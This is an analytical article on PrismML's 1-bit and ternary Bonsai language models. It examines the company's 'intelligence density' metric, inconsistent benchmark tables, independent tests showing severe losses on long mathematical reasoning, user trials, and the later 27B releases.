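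Bonsai 8B's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. Two of them, Liquid AI's LFM2 8B and Arcee's Trinity Nano, use only 1 to 1.5 billion of their weights for any one token, which makes them fast but usually less capable than other models of the same total size. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight R1 model came last with 55.0 despite beating Bonsai 8B on arithmetic and programming. DeepSeek built it to reason at length, and it scored only 15.4 on tool use. Tool use also explains why the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B is only 0.4 points ahead of Bonsai 8B. Without the tool-use benchmark, BFCL, on which Olmo scored 38.4, the gap would be 5.9 points. The table omits Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 models, which people on Hacker News were already comparing with Bonsai 8B. PrismML acknowledges on the download page that the best 16-bit models keep improving.

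PrismML's claims about how much performance the model loses have varied. The February draft that PrismML left on its website gives the model a score of 72, against 74 for "state-of-the-art" 16-bit models, or 97% of their performance. The draft doesn't name the tests or the models behind the 74, and no model in the final table scored exactly that. The page for PrismML's 1-bit 27-billion-weight model, reposted by thoddnn in *1-bit Bonsai 27B*, has the more cautious claim "~90% of FP16 intelligence retained". That claim would also have fit Bonsai 8B, at least on the six launch tests.

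### Two versions of the score table

The launch post and the download page list almost identical averages but different scores for several rival models. On the download page, Qwen3 8B has 84.2 on IFEval instead of 81.5, Olmo has 37.1 instead of 87.1, and LFM2 has 81 on HumanEval+ instead of 61.

The launch post is more trustworthy than the download page because the scores in each row match the printed average, apart from a difference of 0.1 for one model. Several rows on the download page don't match. Olmo's scores there average 62.6, but the page prints 70.9. LFM2's scores average 72.9, which would put it ahead of Bonsai 8B, but the page prints 69.6. Some errors look like copying mistakes. For example, two of Ministral's scores are shifted one column to the left.

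Bonsai 8B's own scores are the same in both places, so the mistakes don't affect the main result, but they make the download page a bad source for comparing Bonsai 8B with other models. The page also lists Llama 3.1 8B's density as 0.074 per GB, but the page's own formula and figures give 0.069.

### How intelligence density works

PrismML defines intelligence density as

−ln(1 − score/100) / size in GB,

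where the score is a model's average over the tests, so 1 − score/100 is its average error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Bonsai 8B has an error rate of 0.295 and a size of 1.15 GB, which gives

−ln(0.295)/1.15 = 1.221/1.15 = 1.06 per GB.

For Qwen3 8B the calculation is

−ln(0.207)/16.38 = 1.575/16.38 = 0.096 per GB.

The ratio is 11.0. PrismML's launch post gives 10.6 because it rounds the second figure to 0.10 before dividing, and the download page gives 10.8 because it rounds Qwen3 8B's size to 16 GB.

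PrismML says it uses a logarithm because improvements get harder as a model approaches a perfect score, so they should count for more. Halving the error rate always adds 0.69 to the top of the fraction, whether the score goes from 50 to 75 or from 90 to 95. A rise from 50 to 55 adds only 0.11. PrismML also points out that the logarithm reduces Bonsai 8B's advantage. Dividing the plain averages by size would give 61.3 points per GB for Bonsai 8B and 4.8 for Qwen3 8B, a ratio of 12.7.

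The logarithm is reasonable. The trouble comes from dividing by size, which varies far more between models than the top of the fraction does. Bonsai 8B's 11-fold advantage is the product of two ratios:

14.2 × 0.775 = 11.0.

The first is how many times smaller Bonsai 8B is, and the second is the ratio of the two logarithms, 1.221 to 1.575. The loss of ability therefore takes only about a fifth off the ratio of the file sizes.

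The benchmark score counts for little in intelligence density, as an extreme case shows. A 1.15 GB file that answered every multiple-choice question at random and got nothing else right would score about 25 on MMLU-Redux, 36 on MuSR and zero on the other four tests, for an average of about 10. Its intelligence density would be 0.093 per GB, almost the same as Qwen3 8B's 0.096.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. Among PrismML's first three models, the smallest has the highest density. bopi-bot lists 2.17 per GB for Bonsai 1.7B and 1.43 for Bonsai 4B, compared with 0.79 for Bonsai 8B on the ten tests in the white paper. bopi-bot doesn't say which tests the smaller models' figures cover. Combined with the file sizes PrismML lists, 0.25 and 0.57 GB, those figures imply average scores of about 42 and 56. Someone whose phone has room for Bonsai 8B would have little reason to choose a model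 that scores about 42 for its higher density.

The effect does not depend on 1-bit weights, because small 16-bit models also have higher densities. bopi-bot gives 0.477 per GB for Qwen3 0.6B, a 16-bit model with 0.6 billion weights, and 0.076 for Qwen3 8B, a larger model from the same family. The smaller model's density is more than six times as high.

### The missing 4-bit comparison

At launch, Hacker News user fxwin objected that PrismML had compared Bonsai 8B only with full-precision models. fxwin thought the definition of intelligence density seemed reasonable, but wanted comparisons with other quantized models of similar size, especially a quantized Qwen3, and called introducing a new measure without them "even more of a red flag". Another user replied that Bonsai's promise lay in going below ordinary 4-bit formats, in the direction ternary models were heading. If so, a comparison with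 4-bit models would be more useful, because Bonsai 8B would have to replace them.

The objection is a strong one, since 4-bit builds are what most people with a laptop would otherwise use. Sukthanker and Cameron describe formats above three bits per weight as "already close to lossless". Suppose a 4-bit Qwen3 8B took 5 GB and still scored 79.3. Its density would be

1.575/5 = 0.315 per GB,

and Bonsai 8B's advantage would fall from 11-fold to 3.4-fold. The assumption of no loss at all is slightly generous, but not by enough to matter. If the 4-bit model lost two points, the advantage would be 3.6-fold. Roughly speaking, PrismML's 11-fold figure combines a 3.3-fold gain that anyone can get from an ordinary 4-bit format with a 3.4-fold gain from going down to one bit.

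PrismML used a 4-bit model as the baseline in its iPhone measurements but published no benchmark scores for it. The company also offers a 4-bit version of Bonsai 8B, which is easy to confuse with that baseline. Each weight in this version still takes one of the same two values, stored as 7 or 9 on a 16-value scale centred on 8, so that programs without 1-bit support can run it. It has exactly the same abilities as the 1-bit model but takes up about 6 GB, because the embeddings and output head stay at 16 bits.

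A better case for Bonsai 8B, and one that doesn't depend on a ratio, comes from comparing models that take up the same amount of memory. PrismML did something similar in its launch post, which charts average score against size for its own three models and 20 others, from 1.2 to 16.4 GB. A model on such a chart is worth considering if no other model is both smaller and better. Before Bonsai, these were four Qwen3 models and Ministral3 3B. The smallest of them, Qwen3 0.6B, takes up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, almost the same as Bonsai 8B. Its density of 0.477 implies an average score of about 44, while Bonsai 8B averaged 60 on the white paper's ten tests. If bopi-bot's figures for both models come from those ten tests, Bonsai 8B scores 16 points higher in the same space, which is a large and useful gain.

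But the competing models in the chart are again 16-bit. At 4 bits, Qwen3 1.7B would take up about 1 GB and Qwen3 4B between 2 and 3 GB. The 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B is the obvious alternative to Bonsai 8B for someone with little more than 1 GB to spare, and PrismML published no score for it.

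## Independent tests of Bonsai 8B

A 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B, which has about the same file size as Bonsai 8B, scores 19 points higher on competition mathematics, but Bonsai 8B scores higher on shorter tasks such as knowledge questions and school arithmetic. PrismML left this comparison out at launch. Sukthanker and Cameron, the Microsoft researchers who developed the ThinkBit compression method, reported these figures in October 2026. Their paper contains by far the most thorough outside test of Bonsai 8B. The other outside evidence is mostly small trials by users.

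### How the Microsoft researchers ran the tests

Sukthanker and Cameron converted every model to 16 bits, which doesn't change its answers, and ran it in vLLM. They scored the models with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program.

In the multiple-choice tests, the program counted the option the model gave the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model didn't write anything. For GSM8K, the arithmetic test, the program showed the model five solved problems and then let it write a short solution.

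MATH-500 and AIME required much longer answers. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. The researchers used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They turned on thinking mode for both tests and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Each model tried every MATH-500 problem four times and every AIME problem 16 times. An attempt counted as correct only if the model finished thinking and then gave the right answer.

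The sampling settings were all within the ranges PrismML suggests, including a temperature of 0.6 (the suggested range is 0.5 to 0.7). But two conditions may have hurt Bonsai 8B. PrismML ran its own tests with thinking mode off and may not have trained the compressed model on long stretches of thinking. Bonsai 8B also has a native limit of 16,384 tokens, so its longest attempts went beyond the range it handles best. This probably affected AIME more than MATH-500, because harder problems take longer to work through.

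The Microsoft researchers were also testing a rival to their own method, ThinkBit. However, they reported several results in which Bonsai beats ThinkBit, and the comparisons that matter most for Bonsai 8B are with Alibaba's models, where Microsoft has no method of its own to favor.

### Modest losses on short answers, severe ones on long reasoning

The table shows the scores of Qwen3 8B and PrismML's two compressed versions of it. The last column is the 1-bit score divided by the 16-bit score.

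| Test | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | Ternary Bonsai 8B | 1-bit Bonsai 8B | Share kept at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven short tests | 70.7 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 88% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 79% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 87.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 89% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 63.4 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 96% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.9 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 74% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 71.2 | 24.4 | 12.6 | 18% |

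The MMLU result is close to PrismML's own. Compression to one bit removed 32% of Qwen3 8B's advantage over guessing, which scores 25, compared with 30% on the similar test PrismML used. On GSM8K the loss was 10 points, twice what PrismML found. The unfamiliar format, with solved examples and no chat markers, may explain some of the difference.

Bonsai 8B solved only four fewer of the 164 programming tasks than the original Qwen3 8B, but the test worked badly in this set-up. The 16-bit Qwen3 14B scored 57.3, lower than Qwen3 8B, and a 4-bit Qwen3 4B beat both with 70.1. Since these three models ranked in reverse order of size, the scores probably depend heavily on how each model handles the test's format. PrismML's figure, a loss of 8.5 points on a stricter version of the same tasks, is more believable.

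On MATH-500, the share of failed attempts rose from 3.1% to 28.2%. On AIME, Qwen3 8B solved an average of 43 of the 60 problems, compared with 15 for ternary Bonsai and 8 for 1-bit Bonsai.

Thinking also helped Bonsai 8B much less than it helped the original model, Qwen3 8B. In PrismML's tests with thinking off, Qwen3 8B scored 84.4 on MATH-500 and Bonsai 8B scored 66.0. In Microsoft's tests with thinking on, they scored 96.9 and 71.8. Thinking therefore seems to have removed about 80% of Qwen3 8B's errors but only 17% of Bonsai 8B's, though these percentages are rough because the two set-ups differ.

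### Why long reasoning suffers most

A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, so a mistake can spoil the rest of the attempt. Suppose compression adds a 2% chance per thousand tokens of a mistake the model never recovers from. It would then spoil about 0.4% of otherwise correct 200-token arithmetic solutions, but about 26% of otherwise correct 15,000-token attempts at an AIME problem.

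Length is probably only part of the explanation. For length alone to explain Bonsai 8B's results, AIME attempts would have to be almost six times as long as those on MATH-500. The individual steps in an AIME solution are also harder, and Sukthanker and Cameron cite earlier work in which quantization below four bits did the most damage on hard problems.

Some compressed models also fail to stop. The researchers measured this on Qwen3 1.7B, which at 16 bits finished its reasoning in 99% of its attempts on MATH-500. Most of its 2-bit versions finished between 47% and 88% of their attempts. In the rest, the model kept going, often repeating itself, until it ran out of tokens. In the most extreme case, a "2-bit" llama.cpp file of Qwen3 8B finished only 40% of its attempts, but 89% of the finished attempts were correct.

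Sukthanker and Cameron don't give this breakdown for Bonsai 8B. Its score means it finished at least 72% of its attempts, so unfinished thinking could account for anywhere from none to all of its failures. The distinction matters because a program can cut the thinking short and ask for an answer, but it can't repair bad reasoning.

When the researchers raised Qwen3 1.7B's limit on thinking from 1,000 tokens to 16,000, the 16-bit model's score on MATH-500 rose from 74.2 to 90.0. The compressed models gained much less. One of ThinkBit's 2-bit versions rose from 40.4 to 45.2, and a popular 2-bit llama.cpp file stayed at 41.4. If Bonsai 8B behaves the same way, its users have good reason to keep thinking short. This would also save memory, since the KV cache for 32,000 tokens is about four times the size of the model.

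### Why multiple-choice scores hide the loss

A multiple-choice test checks only which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the original model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, while the compressed model gives them 0.4 and 0.2 each. Both models get the question right, so compression appears to have done no harm.

Suppose the four options are candidates for the next token in a long calculation. At a temperature of 0.6, the original model would pick one of the three worse tokens about 10% of the time, and the compressed model would do so about 49% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless, but there are many chances for a harmful one in a solution of several thousand tokens.

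The same thing happened when Sukthanker and Cameron removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The average over seven short tests, nearly all of them multiple-choice, stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, while MATH-500 fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. One training stage raised the seven-test average by 3 points but lowered MATH-500 by 4.5.

Bonsai 8B sometimes compares better on tests that aren't multiple choice. The llama.cpp file that rarely finished its reasoning takes up 2.61 GB, more than twice as much as Bonsai 8B, and scores slightly higher on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 59.2 against 57.8. But on MATH-500 it scores 35.2 against Bonsai's 71.8, and on GSM8K Bonsai leads by 30 points. PrismML's method is clearly much better than the one used to make that file, but the MMLU scores alone would not show this.

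The loss on written answers also varies between models. In *Beyond 4 Bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) compressed three models to two bits with a more elaborate format than Bonsai's. All three kept about 90% of their accuracy on question-answering tests, close to the 88% that Bonsai 8B kept on the seven short tests. On tasks that required written answers, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept 51%, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept 62%, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights lost nothing. A compressed model's question-answering score therefore doesn't predict its score on written answers, which has to be tested separately for each model.

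### Bonsai 8B against smaller models of the same file size

A model that fits in about a gigabyte can be a large one stored at very low precision or a small one stored at higher precision. Sukthanker and Cameron tested enough model files to compare these options under the same conditions.

| Model | Size | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 8B, 1-bit | 1.16 GB | 57.8 | 77.8 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 12.6 |
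| Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit | 1.11 GB | 55.7 | 66.0 | 33.5 | 90.8 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 8-bit | 0.64 GB | 40.1 | 41.7 | 20.1 | 76.0 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ThinkBit | 0.52 GB | 47.0 | 58.7 | 25.6 | 73.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, 4-bit | 2.50 GB | 68.3 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 96.3 | 65.3 |

Bonsai 8B leads the 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B by 2 points in knowledge, 12 in arithmetic and 27 in programming, though the programming test's odd rankings make that last figure hard to trust. It trails by 19 points on MATH-500. The paper doesn't report an AIME score for the 4-bit file, but the 16-bit Qwen3 1.7B scored 41.4, and 4-bit storage lowered its MATH-500 score by only 0.4 points. The 4-bit version would probably score around 40 on AIME, three times Bonsai 8B's score.

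The smaller model has to think to reach those scores, which takes time. Models with equal file sizes run at roughly equal speed, so a long solution from Qwen3 1.7B would take much longer than a short one from Bonsai 8B. But Qwen3 1.7B doesn't need to think for long to match Bonsai 8B. With its thinking cut off after 1,000 tokens, the 16-bit version scored 74.2 on MATH-500, slightly more than Bonsai 8B scored with up to 32,000. At the 131 tokens per second that PrismML measured for Bonsai 8B on an M4 Pro, 1,000 tokens take less than 8 seconds.

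Even Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fourteenth as many weights and a file little more than half the size, beats Bonsai 8B on MATH-500, though it is far worse at everything else in the table. Alibaba evidently trained even its smallest model to reason through mathematics at length, and Bonsai 8B lost much of that skill in compression.

Earlier research suggested that a small model at higher precision would outperform a larger one-bit model that uses the same memory. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer found, according to Ogilvy, that four bits per weight gave the best results for a given amount of memory. Bonsai 8B is an exception to that rule on short tasks, but the rule still holds for long reasoning.

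The 4-bit Qwen3 4B is a bigger problem for PrismML. It is 2.5 GB and beats Bonsai 8B on every test in the table, by 7 to 11 points on the short ones and by much more on the long ones. A recent iPhone with 8 GB of memory should have room for it. Bonsai 8B would still generate tokens up to about twice as fast, because its file is less than half the size. So Bonsai 8B is the better choice only if memory is very scarce or speed matters more than accuracy.

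PrismML's own ternary Bonsai 4B, with 4 billion weights, also competes at this size, at about 1.2 GB. *BitMTP* (2026), a paper on making low-bit models predict several tokens at once, reports scores of 79.1 on GSM8K and 61.2 on MATH-500 for a further-trained version of that model. These scores come from a different set-up, but the two papers' GSM8K scores for the ternary 1.7-billion-weight model are close, at 59.7 and 60.0, even though *BitMTP* again used a further-trained version. On that evidence, ternary Bonsai 4B is about as good as 1-bit Bonsai 8B at arithmetic and somewhat worse at competition mathematics.

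### ThinkBit's half-gigabyte model

ThinkBit compresses Qwen3 1.7B to 0.52 GB, less than half the size of Bonsai 8B. The compressed model matches Bonsai 8B on both long mathematics tests, which were run under the same conditions for both models, including the thinking mode, sampling settings and scoring. The differences of 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on AIME are too small to show which model is better. Bonsai 8B does much better on the short tests.

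The method has five stages. The first measures how sensitive each layer is to rounding and uses the result to choose whether its weights can take three, four or eight values. The second searches for good rounded values, one block of the network at a time, so that errors partly cancel. The third trains only the scales, and the fourth is quantization-aware training, which can also change the rounded values. The fifth tests the models from stages three and four on a set of mathematics problems and generally keeps the one that solves more.

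The training text mattered at least as much as these stages. Sukthanker and Cameron first trained on text without complete long solutions, and their 0.52 GB ThinkBit model scored 46.7 on MATH-500, about the same as the 46.4 scored by PrismML's ternary model of nearly the same size. After longer training on a mixture that was about 60% complete reasoning, the ThinkBit model reached 73.0. For Qwen3 8B, the same change raised ThinkBit's score from 86.6 to 92.2 on MATH-500 and from 28.8 to 46.9 on AIME.

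This makes Bonsai's weakness at long reasoning look easier to fix. PrismML has not published its training text, so the gap between Bonsai and ThinkBit may come partly from differences in training text rather than in how the weights are stored. PrismML could probably improve its models by training them on complete solutions. However, ThinkBit's results are for an average of two bits per weight, and nobody has published the same experiment at one bit.

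Larger models also tend to lose less performance. PrismML's 1-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B kept only 31% of the original's score on MATH-500, while Bonsai 8B kept 74%. ThinkBit's losses fell from 18 points at 1.7 billion weights to less than 3 at 14 billion. This pattern is encouraging for PrismML's larger models.

### What users found

Users have tried Bonsai 8B on a wider range of tasks than the researchers did, but with few examples and little control over the conditions. The most systematic trial on Hacker News came from the user nl, whose 25 problems require the model to write and correct SQL database queries using a software tool.

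| Model | Problems solved, of 25 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 8B | 8 | 200 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7 | 976 seconds |
| Nanbeige4.1 3B | 9 | over 2,000 seconds |
| Granite 7B, 4-bit | 4 | 199 seconds |

With only 25 problems, the test can't reliably distinguish the top three models. Eight successes out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 52%.

The speed advantage is much smaller than it looks. nl ran Qwen3.5 and Nanbeige on a GTX 1070, a graphics card from 2016, but ran Bonsai 8B on another person's rented server with an RTX 3090. The newer card reads memory about 3.7 times as fast, which could explain most of the 4.9-fold difference in time. The server's owner had also compressed the KV cache to 4 bits, at least at first, which may have reduced Bonsai 8B's accuracy.

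All 17 of Bonsai 8B's failures were bad tool calls. nl counted wrong SQL separately and found none. Some programs can force a model to produce calls in a valid format, which might prevent some of these failures.

Other users found clear weaknesses in factual knowledge. Asked about the Harry Potter books, Bonsai 8B described James Potter as the son of Sirius Black and the brother of Luna Lovegood. James is Harry's father, Sirius is James's friend, and Luna is not related to either of them. Another user found that the 1.7-billion-weight version "hallucinates like crazy when it doesn't know something". Neither user reported giving the original Qwen3 model the same questions, so the MMLU scores are better evidence than these examples of how much of the problem comes from compression.

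Bonsai 8B also made mistakes when writing web pages. The user jjcm asked for a page that estimates pi by random sampling. The model got the calculation right but left out a working way to start it, and its later corrections left stray symbols that broke the code. Another user asked for a simple timer app, and none of the first attempts ran. One version eventually worked, barely, after Google's Gemini helped to fix it. A page needs several pieces of code that work together, which is harder than writing the single short functions in HumanEval. But a third user got a decent script for drawing a map in R, a language for statistics.

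Trials with a single question are even less reliable. One user reported that Bonsai 8B miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and that the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B counted them correctly. Another user then tried the Qwen model and got a wrong answer.

A more careful comparison with Qwen3.5 covers only PrismML's ternary models. In a Hacker News discussion started in April 2026, the user armanj reported that ternary Bonsai 8B was about as accurate as Qwen3.5 4B. The 1-bit version scored below the ternary one on every Microsoft test, so it would probably be less accurate than Qwen3.5 4B. A user in the Hacker News discussion *Ternary Bonsai* found that a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B "did much better" than the Bonsai model on agent tasks but ran at 70% of its speed.

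### Which tasks suit the model

Bonsai 8B is a good choice for short, self-contained problems on a device with only about a gigabyte to spare. The evidence is strongest for school arithmetic, where an outside test found it clearly ahead of a rival of the same size. It is probably also a good choice for writing short programming functions, although the size of its lead there is doubtful. PrismML reports a good result for following simple instructions, but no outside test has checked this on the 1-bit model.

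The evidence is against using Bonsai 8B for competition-level mathematics or any other task that needs thousands of tokens of reasoning. It is also unreliable on facts that the user doesn't supply in the prompt. It is a bad fit for unsupervised agents that make many tool calls, at least without something to catch malformed calls.

One Hacker News user suggested Bonsai for classification, simple summaries and translation. These are sensible uses because the input contains most of the information needed and the output is usually short, but no published test covers them. A developer with such a task could run a few dozen real examples through both Bonsai 8B and the 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B, which together take up less than 2.5 GB.

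## Three weight values instead of two: the models that followed

Sixteen days after launching Bonsai 8B, PrismML released a ternary version, whose weights can also be zero. It scored 5 points higher on the company's tests but took up nearly twice the space. PrismML has since favoured ternary weights. Of the language models it has released since April 2026, only the 1-bit Bonsai 27B has two-valued weights.

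PrismML made all of these models from Alibaba's Qwen models, and since July it has named the original in its announcements.

| Release (2026) | Number of weights | Values per weight | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai, 31 March | 8, 4 and 1.7 billion | 2 | Qwen3 |
| Ternary Bonsai, 16 April | 8, 4 and 1.7 billion | 3 | Qwen3 |
| Bonsai 27B, 14 July | 27 billion | 2 or 3 | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Bonsai 2 27B, 17 September | 27 billion | 3 | Qwen3.8 27B |
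| Bonsai 2, smaller models, 15 October | 9, 4 and 2 billion | 3 | Qwen3.5 |
| Bonsai 2.5 27B, 24 November | 27 billion | 3 | Qwen3.8 27B |

### What a zero adds

A program restores a ternary weight with the formula

w = s · t,

where t is −1, 0 or 1 and s is again a 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights. When t is 0, the network ignores that input. A 1-bit weight can't be switched off in this way. Even if an input hardly matters, the network has to add or subtract it at full strength, and other weights have to cancel the result.

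At one bit, the invented weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.004 and −0.027 all took the size 0.0185, leaving a squared error of 26%. The best ternary version is 0.029, 0, 0 and −0.029, which reduces the error to 9%. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, PrismML's download page for one of the later models, gives essentially this reason for adding zero: having more values to choose from recovers more of the original model's behaviour.

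### Packing three values into bits

A choice between two values takes one bit. A choice among three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which is why people call ternary models "1.58-bit". With the scale included, the minimum is

1.585 + 16/128 ≈ 1.71 bits per weight.

A single weight cannot be stored in 1.585 bits, so PrismML's first ternary models used 2 bits for each, or 2.125 with the scale. A denser method stores several weights as one number. Five ternary values have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and a byte can represent 256 values, so five weights fit in one byte.

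To pack them, the program adds 1 to each value and reads the results as the digits of a number in base 3. The values −1, 0, 1, 1 and −1 become the digits 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, which stand for

0 × 81 + 1 × 27 + 2 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 51.

Dividing 51 by 3 repeatedly and keeping the remainders gives the digits back in reverse order. Storing five weights per byte takes 8/5 = 1.6 bits per weight, within 1% of the minimum. A group of 128 weights needs 26 bytes plus 2 for the scale, so the 28 bytes come to 1.75 bits per weight. Cornelißen lists the same figure for PTQ1_0, the denser format PrismML introduced in September, so PTQ1_0 probably packs weights this way.

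| Storage method | Bytes per 128 weights | Bits per weight | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 18 | 1.125 | 1.15 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Ternary, theoretical minimum | 27.4 | 1.71 | 1.75 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Ternary, five weights per byte | 28 | 1.75 | 1.79 GB | 5.99 GB |
| Ternary, 2 bits each, groups of 128 | 34 | 2.125 | 2.18 GB | 7.25 GB |
| Ternary, 2 bits each, groups of 64 | 36 | 2.25 | 2.30 GB | 7.67 GB |

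The 8B sizes follow from the bits per weight. *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the last three 27B sizes, which are those of the Bonsai 2.5 files. The last row exists because standard llama.cpp uses groups of 64 weights for this format. PrismML's models have one scale per 128 weights, so the file stores each scale twice.

PrismML has tended to advertise the theoretical minimum size of its ternary models. In its April press release, PrismML (2026) gave the ternary 8B model's size as about 1.75 GB and said it needed about 600 MB more than the 1-bit version. The downloadable file was 2.18 GB, which is 1.03 GB more than the 1-bit version. In July the company announced a ternary 27B model of 5.9 GB, though the download page made clear that the file was 7.2 GB. The September packing reduced the download to 5.93 GB.

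### The ternary 8B model

The ternary and 1-bit versions of the 8B model can be compared directly because PrismML made both from Qwen3-8B and published scores for both on the same six tests.

| Test | 1-bit Bonsai 8B | Ternary Bonsai 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 83.0 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 50.0 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 88.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
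| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.8 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 65.7 | 73.9 | 81.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 75.5 | 79.3 |

Adding the third value recovered 5.0 of the 8.8 points that the 1-bit model had lost, so the ternary model kept 95% of Qwen3 8B's average score, compared with 89% for the 1-bit model. It gained most in tool use and knowledge, where the 1-bit model had lost most, but it still scored 10 points below Qwen3 8B on knowledge. The Microsoft researchers' tests ranked the three models in the same order.

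The ternary model is also almost as fast as the 1-bit model. On an M4 Pro with llama.cpp, PrismML measured 76 tokens per second for the ternary model and 85 for the 1-bit model. The ternary model is only 11% slower, even though its file is 1.9 times the size, because much of the time per token is spent on work other than reading weights. It is the better choice for anyone with another gigabyte of memory to spare.

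Releasing the ternary models was a sensible decision, even though the ternary model does worse than the 1-bit model on PrismML's own measure, intelligence density. It scores 0.645 per GB, 39% lower than the 1-bit model's 1.062. Hassibi called intelligence density "a defining metric of next-generation AI" in the press release for the ternary models.

### One bit against three values at 27 billion weights

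In July, PrismML released the first Bonsai models with 27 billion weights, again in both forms. They can also take images. PrismML tested them in thinking mode on 15 benchmarks. This time the comparison included ordinary quantized versions of the same Qwen model, as Hacker News users had requested when Bonsai 8B came out.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Size | Average score | Share of 16-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
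| 16-bit original | 54 GB | 85.07 | 100% |
| Ordinary 4-bit | 17.6 GB | 84.99 | 99.9% |
| Ternary Bonsai | 5.9 GB (7.2 GB as shipped) | 80.49 | 94.6% |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 3.9 GB | 76.11 | 89.5% |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 9.4 GB | 72.73 | 85.5% |

The 1-bit model scored 3.4 points higher than an ordinary "2-bit" file 2.4 times its size, which is strong evidence for PrismML's compression method. But the 4-bit version lost almost no accuracy, so people with room for its 17.6 GB have no reason to choose either Bonsai model for accuracy.

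The 1-bit version of the 27B model kept 89.5% of the original's average score, and Bonsai 8B kept 88.9%. These averages cover different abilities, so their similarity doesn't show that 1-bit compression is just as harmful to a model with three times as many weights. PrismML tested Bonsai 8B on six tests with thinking switched off, which left out the long reasoning at which the model later did very badly. The 27B average includes long reasoning, and the larger model did far better at it.

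| Category | Qwen3.6 27B | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Programming (3) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use (2) | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Instructions (2) | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (2) | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images (2) | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |

The mathematics category consists of GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME. PrismML's announcement gives only the category average for the 1-bit model, 91.7. To reach that, the model must have averaged at least 83 on AIME, even with perfect scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. The original averaged 93, so the 1-bit model kept at least 89% of its AIME score. In Microsoft's tests, Bonsai 8B kept 18%. The test years and conditions differ, and PrismML ran the 27B tests itself, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Larger models do seem to lose much less from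 1-bit compression, at least in mathematics.

Tool use remained a weakness. The 1-bit model lost 14 points there and the ternary model lost 6.

PrismML also quoted an intelligence density of 0.53 per GB for the 1-bit 27B model, describing intelligence density as the measure it had introduced with Bonsai 8B. However, it had changed the formula from the natural logarithm to the base-2 logarithm, which makes every figure 44% higher. With the original formula, the 27B model's density is 0.37 per GB, about a third of the 1.06 that PrismML had published for Bonsai 8B.

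### Why PrismML released two versions in July

PrismML wrote that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB for a model, including the KV cache and other working data. The 7.2 GB ternary file is too large for that, but the 1-bit file fits. PrismML therefore offered the 1-bit version for phones and the ternary version for laptops, where quality matters more.

The 27B model also eases the memory problem that limits Bonsai 8B in long conversations, mostly because of Alibaba's newer Qwen design. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so each token adds less than half as much to the cache as in Bonsai 8B. According to PrismML, the cache takes up about 4.3 GB for the full 262,000 tokens when stored in 4 bits.

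In *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one early user thought the 1-bit model gave better answers than the "2-bit" one, apparently meaning the ternary version. The user found the 1-bit model "extremely verbose in thinking" but said the other was more often confidently wrong. This ranking contradicts PrismML's scores, but it is one person's impression. The user ran both on a 16 GB graphics card and clearly preferred a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has fewer parameters but takes up a similar amount of memory.

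Another participant measured the speed of the 1-bit model on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer. It generated 43 tokens per second with little text in its context and 31 after 32,768 tokens. PrismML also supplies a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check all at once. PrismML reports that its helper for the ternary version raised generation speed by 34% on an H100. On the DGX Spark, however, the helper slowed the 1-bit model to 29 tokens per second, and to fewer than 4 after 32,768 tokens. The software did not support one of the necessary operations on that chip, so the slowdown reflects the state of the software more than the merits of the technique.

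### Bonsai 2 and the 98.2% claim

In September, PrismML replaced the ternary 27B model with Bonsai 2 27B, made from the newer Qwen3.8 27B. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that the model kept 98.2% of the original's performance, up from 95% in July, and calls the release "practically 'lossless'".

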